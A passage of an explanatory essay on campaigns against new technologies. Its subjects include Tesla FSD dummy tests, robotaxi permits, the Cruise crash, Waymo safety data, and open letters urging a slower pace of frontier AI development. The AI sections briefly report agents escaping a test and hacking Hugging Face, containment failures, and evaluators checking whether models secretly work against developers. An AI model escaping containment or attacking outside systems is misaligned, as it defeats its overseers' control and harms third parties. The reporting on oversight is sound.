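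Recall was worth the most to its maker, since Microsoft needed a reason for people to buy new computers. But Microsoft also sold more than $20 billion of security products and services a year, and its reputation had already suffered. In April 2024 a US government review board had blamed its poor security culture for letting Chinese hackers read officials' email. On 3 May its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security before everything else. Smith was answering questions from a House committee about those failures on the day Microsoft pulled Recall from the launch.

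Recall came back and Apple's scanner did not, perhaps partly because of the products' value, but probably more because of the kind of objection each faced. Beaumont and Hagenah had found faults in Recall that engineers could repair in a few months. Apple's critics objected to any scanning on the phone, so Apple could satisfy them only by abandoning it.

Clearview AI, like Palantir, had no consumer business that bad publicity could hurt. It built a face-search service for police from billions of photographs copied from the internet. Newspapers exposed it in January 2020, months before the big companies withdrew. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that it had run nearly a million searches for American police.

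## Driverless cars on public roads, 2022 to 2026

Tesla could sell its driving software to American car owners without federal approval. But a company that wants to run robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) may need a state permit, and some states don't allow them.

### Tesla and the child-sized dummies

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the owner must watch the road and take over when it goes wrong. In 2022 customers were trying an unfinished version, FSD Beta, on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, does not approve such software in advance, but it can investigate after a release and press the maker for a recall.

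Dan O'Dowd, who runs Green Hills Software and founded a campaign group called the Dawn Project, wanted Tesla's FSD Beta software banned. Stumpf (2022), in *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin*, reports that O'Dowd bought a full-page advertisement against it in the New York Times in January 2022, then ran for the US Senate in California and won 1.1% of the Democratic primary vote. O'Dowd had relevant expertise and no ties to Tesla, but Stumpf calls Green Hills a competitor in the driverless-car business, which gave O'Dowd a possible commercial motive.

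In August 2022 the Dawn Project released a video in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a stationary child-sized dummy three times. The team had marked out a 120-yard lane with traffic cones and put the dummy in the car's path. O'Dowd used the results in a television advertisement urging the Senate to ban the software, according to Askew's *Industry experts cast doubt over controversial Tesla Full Self Driving failure tests* (2022).

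Electrek (2022), a news site about electric cars, objected that the team had never switched FSD on. In the edited footage, the car's screen showed no Autopilot icon and the line predicting its path was grey. The Dawn Project then published raw footage in which FSD appeared to be on, and the driver swore in an affidavit that it was. Tesla owners tried the test themselves, and some of their cars avoided the dummy while others hit it.

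Tesla's lawyers demanded that O'Dowd withdraw the videos, and he refused. Their letter, *Cease and Desist* (2022), called the tests "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent" and pointed out that two Tesla models had avoided child dummies in tests by the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. But the institute was testing automatic emergency braking, so its results don't show what the cars do when FSD is driving.

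The Dawn Project's next tests were better. In October 2022 it pulled a dummy across a public road in Goleta, California, and filmed the car's display on each run to show that FSD was on. It reported that FSD repeatedly ran the dummy down. The Los Angeles Times (2023) wrote that O'Dowd had also invited regulators, Tesla and its fans to check his methods. One fan, the investment manager Ross Gerber, took O'Dowd for a ride in his own Tesla and had to brake hard when FSD ignored a stop sign.

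These tests showed that FSD could fail at something any human driver must get right, and that testers needed no elaborate trick to make it fail. They did not measure how often FSD would hit a child in ordinary driving, and an attentive owner might have braked in time.

California's legislature took up a narrower problem, the name of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature. State senator Lena Gonzalez sponsored a bill because she was frustrated by how slowly the state's Department of Motor Vehicles was moving, according to IoT World Today's *California Passes Bill Targeting Tesla’s 'Full Self Driving' Feature* (2022). From January 2023 the law required dealers and manufacturers to tell buyers what a partly automated feature can and cannot do, and prohibited names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think the car could drive itself. The law did not name Tesla, despite headlines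 such as IoT World Today's *California Bans Tesla From Calling Tech ‘Full Self Driving’* (2022), and the company kept using the name.

The DMV had already opened its own case against Tesla's marketing, but it did not decide until December 2025 that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. By then Tesla had changed the second name to make clear that a driver must supervise. It dropped "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing in time to avoid a suspension of its licences to make and sell cars, as California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports. The case restricted Tesla's advertising, and customers could use the software throughout.

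In February 2023 NHTSA got Tesla to recall 362,758 cars because FSD Beta could roll through stop signs, go straight from a turn-only lane or exceed speed limits. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but fixed the faults with a remote software update.

The Dawn Project broadcast a commercial during the Super Bowl, the American football final, four days before the recall became public. The commercial can't have caused the recall, because NHTSA had asked Tesla for it in January. There is also little sign that the dummy tests did, since the faults NHTSA listed did not include hitting children. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the commercial would "greatly increase public awareness that a Tesla can drive itself".

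### The Austin launch

By 2025 Tesla was planning a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, and had a strong reason to launch quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts expected Tesla's quarterly car deliveries to fall by 14%, and that Musk was trying to shift investors' attention from car sales to robotaxis. The first few cars would earn almost nothing in fares, but a postponement could have hurt the share price.

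On 12 June the Dawn Project staged a public demonstration in an Austin neighbourhood to show a Tesla failing. A coordinator borrowed a Model Y on Tesla's 48-hour test drive and rented a school bus. As the Tesla approached, the bus flashed its red lights and extended its stop sign, which legally requires traffic to stop, and a volunteer pulled a child-sized dummy into the road. The Dawn Project (2025) says the car passed the bus and hit the dummy in all eight runs. The Austin Chronicle also counted eight and added that after each collision the car paused for a few seconds, then drove on and ran over the dummy again. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* counted six runs, all failures.

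Even a few runs can show a high failure rate in one situation. If the car fails with probability p each time, the chance of eight failures in a row is p⁸. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 0.69, so eight failures out of eight mean, with 95% confidence, that the car fails in at least 69% of such runs. Six failures out of six would give 61%. The calculation assumes the runs were independent, and it applies only to that car on that street.

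Carscoops, a car news site, objected that the customer version of FSD is meant for a "fully attentive driver". This was a good defence of the product Tesla was already selling, but a poor defence of a driverless taxi. Tesla could more convincingly reply that the robotaxis would use a newer version of the software, which outsiders could not borrow and test.

The event was also a protest. The Dawn Project organised it with Tesla Takedown, which had held rallies against Musk across the country, and the local group ResistAustin. One ResistAustin leader told the Chronicle that Musk was an enabler of authoritarians. The political partners probably brought a bigger audience, but they made it easier for Tesla's supporters to dismiss the result.

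Six days later, seven of the state legislature's 181 members, all Democrats, wrote to Tesla. They asked it to delay its launch until 1 September, when a new law on driverless cars would take effect, or to show before launching that it complied with that law (Government Technology). They had no power to require either. Tesla started carrying paying passengers on 22 June, in a small number of Model Ys with an employee in the front passenger seat.

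Musk had told CNBC in May, before the demonstration and the letter, that the service would probably start with ten cars and then grow to 20, 30 and 40. The objectors were therefore not the reason Tesla chose a small launch.

Waiting until September would not have tested the cars much. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company to get state authorisation before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The company must state that its cars can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails, have a recording device and insurance, and meet federal standards. It must also give the state a plan for how firefighters, police and ambulance crews should deal with the cars. If the paperwork is complete, the department "shall approve" the application. Officials do not give the car a driving test, so a company could get authorisation even if its software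 had just driven past a stopped school bus eight times.

The requirement also came later than the legislators had suggested, because state agencies still had to write the detailed rules. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* gives 28 May 2026 as the first day the department could enforce authorisations, 11 months after Tesla's launch.

The department can now suspend or restrict an authorisation if a car is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury. It must first give the company time to fix the problem. If the department then acts, the company can ask for a review and a hearing, and it automatically gets its authorisation back if the state does not hold the hearing within 60 days. Cities can't impose their own rules. Texas can therefore take unsafe cars off the road, but only after their release and through a slow procedure.

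In September 2026 Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, in Austin. Passengers have no way to control it in an emergency, as Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) notes. The Dawn Project claims in a report to Congress that Tesla's Austin robotaxis have crashed about four times as often as the average human driver, even with safety monitors on board. That comparison is uncertain because robotaxi companies have to report minor bumps that human drivers often don't report, and in 2025 Tesla kept the descriptions of its crashes out of the public federal data, so outsiders could not tell which ones were minor.

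### Cruise in San Francisco

San Francisco's officials had more first-hand evidence than the campaigners in Austin, but no more power. In California the DMV decides whether a company may run cars without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge passengers. In 2023 Cruise (then controlled by General Motors) and Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) asked the commission to let them charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

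The city's fire and transport departments objected because driverless cars had stopped in front of fire engines, driven into emergency scenes and held up buses. The fire department had counted 55 incidents in 2023 by early August. Transport officials complained that the companies did not have to report most of these unplanned stops, so the state could not judge how serious the problem was.

Cruise answered with figures showing few crashes and with newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers". The figures did not address the departments' complaint. A driverless car may hit fewer people than a human driver and still block more fire engines, and crash figures do not include ambulance delays.

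Taxi drivers and other residents protested in the streets. In July a group called Safe Street Rebel found that placing a traffic cone on a car's bonnet would immobilise the car until someone removed the cone, and encouraged other people to try it. This was both a protest and a demonstration of a failure, although it was better evidence of how easily pranksters could stop the cars than of how often the cars would hurt somebody.

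The commission postponed its vote twice, then approved both applications on 10 August by three votes to one. One of the three who voted in favour, John Reynolds, had been a lawyer at Cruise. He acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed in their potential to make roads safer.

The next evening several Cruise cars stalled together and blocked a street. A week after the vote, another Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency, and the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet. The city's objections may have made officials quicker to act, but the DMV imposed this restriction only after the collision.

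On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver in the Cruise car's place might also have hit her, but few would have driven on without checking where she was.

The DMV said that Cruise had shown it video of the impact but not of the dragging, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, that a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted it, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, but it criticised the company's "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise later admitted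 to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, having put more than $10 billion into Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

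The campaign alone probably would not have taken Cruise off the streets. The same departments had opposed Waymo, which the commission approved on the same day as Cruise. Waymo had no comparable crash or false report, and it kept its permits and expanded. At most, the campaign contributed to the two postponements and gave regulators a record of earlier problems.

The crash is harder to separate from Cruise's handling of it, because the DMV relied on both. General Motors might eventually have left the business without either. Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 without a similar scandal.

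### Where states and cities have held robotaxis back

Opponents had more success in states where the law did not already allow driverless cars, because there they only had to prevent a change.

| Place | Rule on robotaxis | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The state must approve a complete application, and cities cannot regulate | Tesla and Waymo carry passengers |
| California | Companies need permits from two state agencies | Waymo carries passengers |
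| New York | State law requires a human driver | No driverless service |
| Massachusetts | No state law permits driverless cars | Bills are pending |
| Minneapolis | The council voted to require a human monitor in each car | The mayor vetoed the rule |

In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting companies run a limited number of robotaxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February. Her spokesperson said that after conversations with legislators and others, "it was clear that the support was not there". WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026) reports that self-driving cars were deeply unpopular in a statewide poll that month, and that a drivers' group had collected more than 20,000 signatures for a ban.

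New York City taxi drivers fought the plan even though it excluded the city. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, argued that drivers who lost work upstate would come to the city to look for it (Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026)). Open Plans, a transport campaign group, said that Waymo's cars did not suit the city's streets. The drivers also raised safety, but their main complaint was about jobs, which Waymo could not address by improving its software.

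In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) attributed the company's failure there to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions, but Waymo has not given up. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reported on the two companies' lobbying of state officials in the first half of the year. The total is a poor measure of lobbying on robotaxis, because $12.7 million of it came from an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to insurance law. In September a new Waymo-backed group, whose members include several well-known former officials, began to campaign for self-driving cars as a way to make roads safer.

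In Boston, city councillors tried in 2025 to keep driverless cars out until someone had established that they were safe and would not harm workers. The Teamsters union held rallies there. But Waymo's main obstacle is that Massachusetts has no law permitting driverless cars. BGR's *Waymo Wants To Deploy In This State* reported in February 2026 that the company had not yet applied even to test its cars in the city, although a committee chairman in the state legislature supported it.

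The same arguments came up that autumn at a hearing in neighbouring Cambridge (Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026)). Union members said that Waymos had driven through crime scenes and blocked ambulances elsewhere, and one councillor called the city's seventeenth-century street plan dangerous enough already. Rachel Tanenhaus, who coordinates disability access for the city, disagreed. Some ride-hailing drivers discriminate against disabled passengers, and she called driverless cars "a key to independence" for people who cannot drive.

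Minneapolis came close to restricting robotaxis. On 1 October 2026 its council voted 7–6 to require every robotaxi to have a licensed driver in the driver's seat, paid at least the minimum wage. Waymo called this a "de facto ban", which was fair, since a robotaxi with a paid driver saves no labour. Mayor Jacob Frey agreed with Waymo and vetoed the rule. On 15 October the council failed to get the nine votes it needed to override him, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares*.

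The Minneapolis measure was called "Workers Drive Minneapolis", which shows how much the dispute was about employment, but its supporters also cited safety. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* lists cases of Waymos blocking emergency crews and passing stopped school buses, even after the company was supposed to have fixed that problem. Waymo replied that nearly 500 people had died in crashes in Minnesota in 2024, and that the state's branch of Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several organisations for blind people supported the company.

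In neighbouring St. Paul, the council voted 7–0 to study, before commercial service begins, how the cars would affect jobs, public transport, emergency services and disabled people. Mass Transit's *MN* reports that the council wants to have standards ready by then. St. Paul has a better chance than San Francisco of getting useful information from the companies, because it can ask while they still want something from the city.

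### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the strongest safety evidence of any robotaxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers every mile Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, using police crash records and estimates of the miles people drove.

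Waymo's cars were in two crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 85% fewer than the about 13 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. These figures come from a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but all its authors worked for Waymo. Outsiders can check part of it, because companies must report crashes to the regulator, NHTSA, which publishes the reports.

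The 85% figure is based on only two crashes. If Waymo's true rate were about half the human rate, its cars would have had around seven serious crashes on average over that distance, and the chance of two or fewer would have been about 3%. So the cars very likely have fewer serious crashes than human drivers on these roads, but it is less certain that the reduction is as large as 85%.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo's cars were newer than the average car. The study excluded motorways and included little driving in snow, which matters for Boston and Minneapolis. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing, though this is less of a problem for serious injuries. The record also combines several versions of the software.

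Insurance claims are a second check. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims, which mostly concern crashes that the insured driver may have caused. Waymo's cars had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, less than half of the 275 million fatality-free miles in RAND's calculation. Those miles were also not free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but a fair comparison has to include this death because the figures for human drivers also count deaths like it.

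Keeping such cars out of a city can lead to more serious crashes. Suppose a fleet would replace 20 million miles of human driving a year. Those miles would lead to about 4.6 serious crashes at the human rate in the study and about 0.7 at Waymo's rate, so a year's delay would mean about four extra serious crashes. If Waymo's true rate is half the human one, the delay would mean about two extra crashes instead of four. Both estimates assume that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile someone would otherwise have driven. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, so the delay would probably lead to fewer extra crashes than these estimates.

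## Open letters and marches against frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Opponents of robotaxis could ask a state or city to withhold permission, but in early 2023 nobody in the United States needed permission to train or release a frontier model. People who wanted to slow the work therefore wrote open letters to all the developers at once, and later also wrote to governments and marched past the companies' offices.

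### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter. It called on all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write common safety rules, and outside experts would audit the results. Other AI research could continue. The signers included Bengio, Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that more than 50,000 people signed in under two months.

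To find out why experts had signed the letter, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of the early signatories, received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people. They wrote their paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, one of the interviewees, thought that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

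Only about a quarter of the people emailed for the study replied, so it can't show what the other signatories believed. The study is still a good reason not to treat a signature as agreement with a text. It also makes the letter harder to judge, because many of the experts behind the letter wanted publicity and got a great deal of it.

Researchers who refused to sign had very different objections. Gebru and three colleagues who had worked with her on an earlier critique of language models wrote that the letter focused on hypothetical future systems and neglected existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group, argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for two decades,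 wrote in Time that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little, and that he wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

Gebru's group was closer to the signatories than the letter's wording suggests. Most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec heard from did not expect an apocalypse either, and many worried about misinformation and lost jobs. The objection from LeCun and Ng is harder to reconcile with the letter. If governments regulate only products, developers don't have to prove anything until a release is near, and they can learn from their mistakes afterwards. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed, replied in effect that software normally improves this way, but that with AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right". The disagreement depends on whether the first serious failure would be small enough to learn from.

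No developer announced a pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he presented this as its existing plan, and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Google said in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Reiner suspected companies had slowed a little, but admitted nobody could know.

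### Two appeals in 2025

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assessed dangerous capabilities. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August 2025, 60 British members of parliament and peers accused Google of breaking this promise. They asked the company to commit to a timetable for future safety reports and to name the outside bodies that had tested its models. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments.

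This request was much easier to grant than a pause because it concerned a single company and a promise that company had already made. Google could have met it with almost no effort or expense. But the letter came five months after the release, too late to delay it. The legislators who signed the letter could embarrass Google, but the Seoul promise was voluntary, so nobody could penalise the company for publishing late.

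In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence demand for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform people at virtually every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported over 700 signatories on the day. They included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. AI Safety Newsletter later reported a total of over 50,000.

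The range of signatories suggests that worry about superintelligence was no longer confined to one political camp. It is weaker evidence about the technology, since few of the celebrities could assess it. Russell told reporters that the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, though the two might be hard to tell apart in practice. LeCun considers today's language models a technological dead end, while Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Bengio, fears what they may lead to. Scientists who disagree this much may not reach a consensus for decades. The statement also did not specify who should impose the prohibition, and a year later demonstrators were still asking the American and Chinese governments to impose one.

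### Insiders ask for the means to slow down

Employees had also written open letters. In one from 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from discussing risks outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

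"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had much more support from management. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at launch, all employees of companies building frontier models. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. The total passed 1,200 the next day. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

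The signatories believed AI companies might be close to automating their own research. Each generation of models could then help build the next, and capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

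Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", said that they wanted only the option of a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This helps explain why chief executives could sign. The 2023 letter would have delayed every developer by six months, but "Pacing the Frontier" would not slow them unless Washington acted, and then it would slow their competitors just as much.

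### Why a developer will not slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' problem a prisoner's dilemma, the standard term for a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

Suppose there are five equal developers, and each one that keeps racing adds $1 billion to every developer's expected losses from an accident that would damage the whole industry. A developer that slows down alone loses $4 billion in business to its rivals and avoids only the $1 billion in expected losses that its own racing added, so it ends up $3 billion worse off. If all five slow down, customers have no better alternative. Each developer then loses perhaps $2 billion in postponed sales but avoids $5 billion in expected losses, so it ends up $3 billion better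 off. But a developer that secretly keeps racing while the other four wait still avoids $4 billion in expected losses. If it also wins $3 billion in extra business, it ends up $7 billion better off. So each developer has a reason to race whether the others race or wait.

When Wolfowitz dropped SERVE, the Pentagon had no competitor to lose its voters to, and it got the whole benefit of avoiding a doubtful election. Persuading a single buyer can therefore be enough, but a letter to five developers has to persuade all of them and convince each that the other four will keep their word.

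The same reasoning applies between countries. American developers and officials fear that a slowdown at home would give China the lead. People outside the companies also have a lot of money at stake, since Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

Open letters can help companies slow down together by showing each one that people at its rivals would also like to. When Google and OpenAI employees jointly opposed government pressure over military AI, they wrote that the pressure worked only "if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). But letters do not stop companies from cheating. That requires someone who can check what the companies are doing and penalize broken promises.

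### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

On 12 September Amodei went further than the July letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), though he did not want to halt training. His reasons were that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

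He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have, to check whether it was following its own safety rules. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The order makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma because developers will trust an agreement more if someone inside each company can report a breach.

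Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no promise. He also thought research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). The other two steps needed governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

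By late November both companies had agreements with evaluators, but on very different terms:

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Assess models, safety practices and incidents | Six researchers with access close to an employee's. They publish without Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Examine how Anthropic trains and releases models | Anthropic pays |
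| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | A second, broader assessment depends on further agreement |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks. No publication of results about internal models |
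| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic is close to what Amodei promised. Its researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. The company can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

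Accenture is a more doubtful choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued publicly that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should do this work. A company that Anthropic pays is not fully an outside expert. It might still find serious problems, but it has a reason to play them down.

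OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, and they fall well short of Altman's pledge. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the projects are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. No evaluator is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's first step. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the voluntary accord that it and five other companies signed at the White House on 29 September. That is plausible, because the accord mentions only working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

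In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot check either account. Even if OpenAI is right about the rules, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, who depend on those conversations.

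The way the pledge spread is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a company can use market pressure to make its rivals more responsible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman matched the promise within hours, so the prisoner's dilemma does not fully explain the companies' behavior. But a promise is easy to copy, and OpenAI copied less of the access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises a more basic objection, that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence by taking part in it.

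Even with full access, evaluators could not veto a release. METR can publish a damning report, but Anthropic decides whether to release the model. Evaluators would also still face the gap between tests and real use, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, stressed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Employee-level access can narrow that gap because it lets evaluators examine training and internal use as well as test results.

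### The scientists' letter of October 2026

In late October another group of scientists asked developers to keep hacking-capable models "air-gapped", or physically cut off from the internet, until there were standard ways to connect them safely. They also wanted an international body to set those standards, and developers to report every containment failure to it and eventually to the public. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports only "more than 200", perhaps from an earlier count.

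LeCun did not sign. He said the recent incidents were mostly engineering mistakes, not signs of an existential threat, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. He may well be right about the causes, since the scientists also blamed badly isolated test environments. But an air gap protects against engineering mistakes, so someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still want developers to disconnect a hacking program from outside networks before testing it. LeCun's objection is stronger against a permanent international body, which would be a large institution to create for a problem that competent engineers could fix.

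The European Commission also gave the scientists no reason to expect it to create a new body. Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, told Reuters that the European Union's AI Act was already sufficient to manage the risk of uncontrolled systems. She was probably not responding to the letter, since TVN24 dates her remark to a Friday, apparently just before the letter came out on a Tuesday.

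An air gap would cost developers less than a general pause, because they could keep training and selling most models. But many tests of AI agents involve using websites, so a developer that tests without internet access learns less about how its product will behave after release. The scientists allowed for this by asking for an air gap only at first and by default.

Their signatures carry different weight from those on "Pacing the Frontier". Employees have seen unreleased models and internal incident reports, so when they say that AI may soon automate AI research, they may know something that outsiders can't. They also have the bargaining power that Belfield described. Most would lose money if a slowdown reduced the value of their shares, so their warning goes against their interests.

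However, an insider's signature is better evidence when the employer dislikes it. OpenAI helped to write "Pacing the Frontier", and nobody risked a job by signing it. The employees who signed in 2024 and the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had more to lose. Sceptics can also point out that dramatic warnings advertise a company's technology, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

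Outside scientists such as Hinton and Bengio don't need a developer's approval and can ask for things developers don't want, as they did with compulsory incident reports. But they depend on what the companies disclose. They knew about the escapes because the developers or their victims had reported them, and they had no way to count unreported ones. So insiders are more useful for establishing that a risk exists, and outsiders for judging whether the proposed remedy is adequate or merely convenient for the companies.

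### The marches

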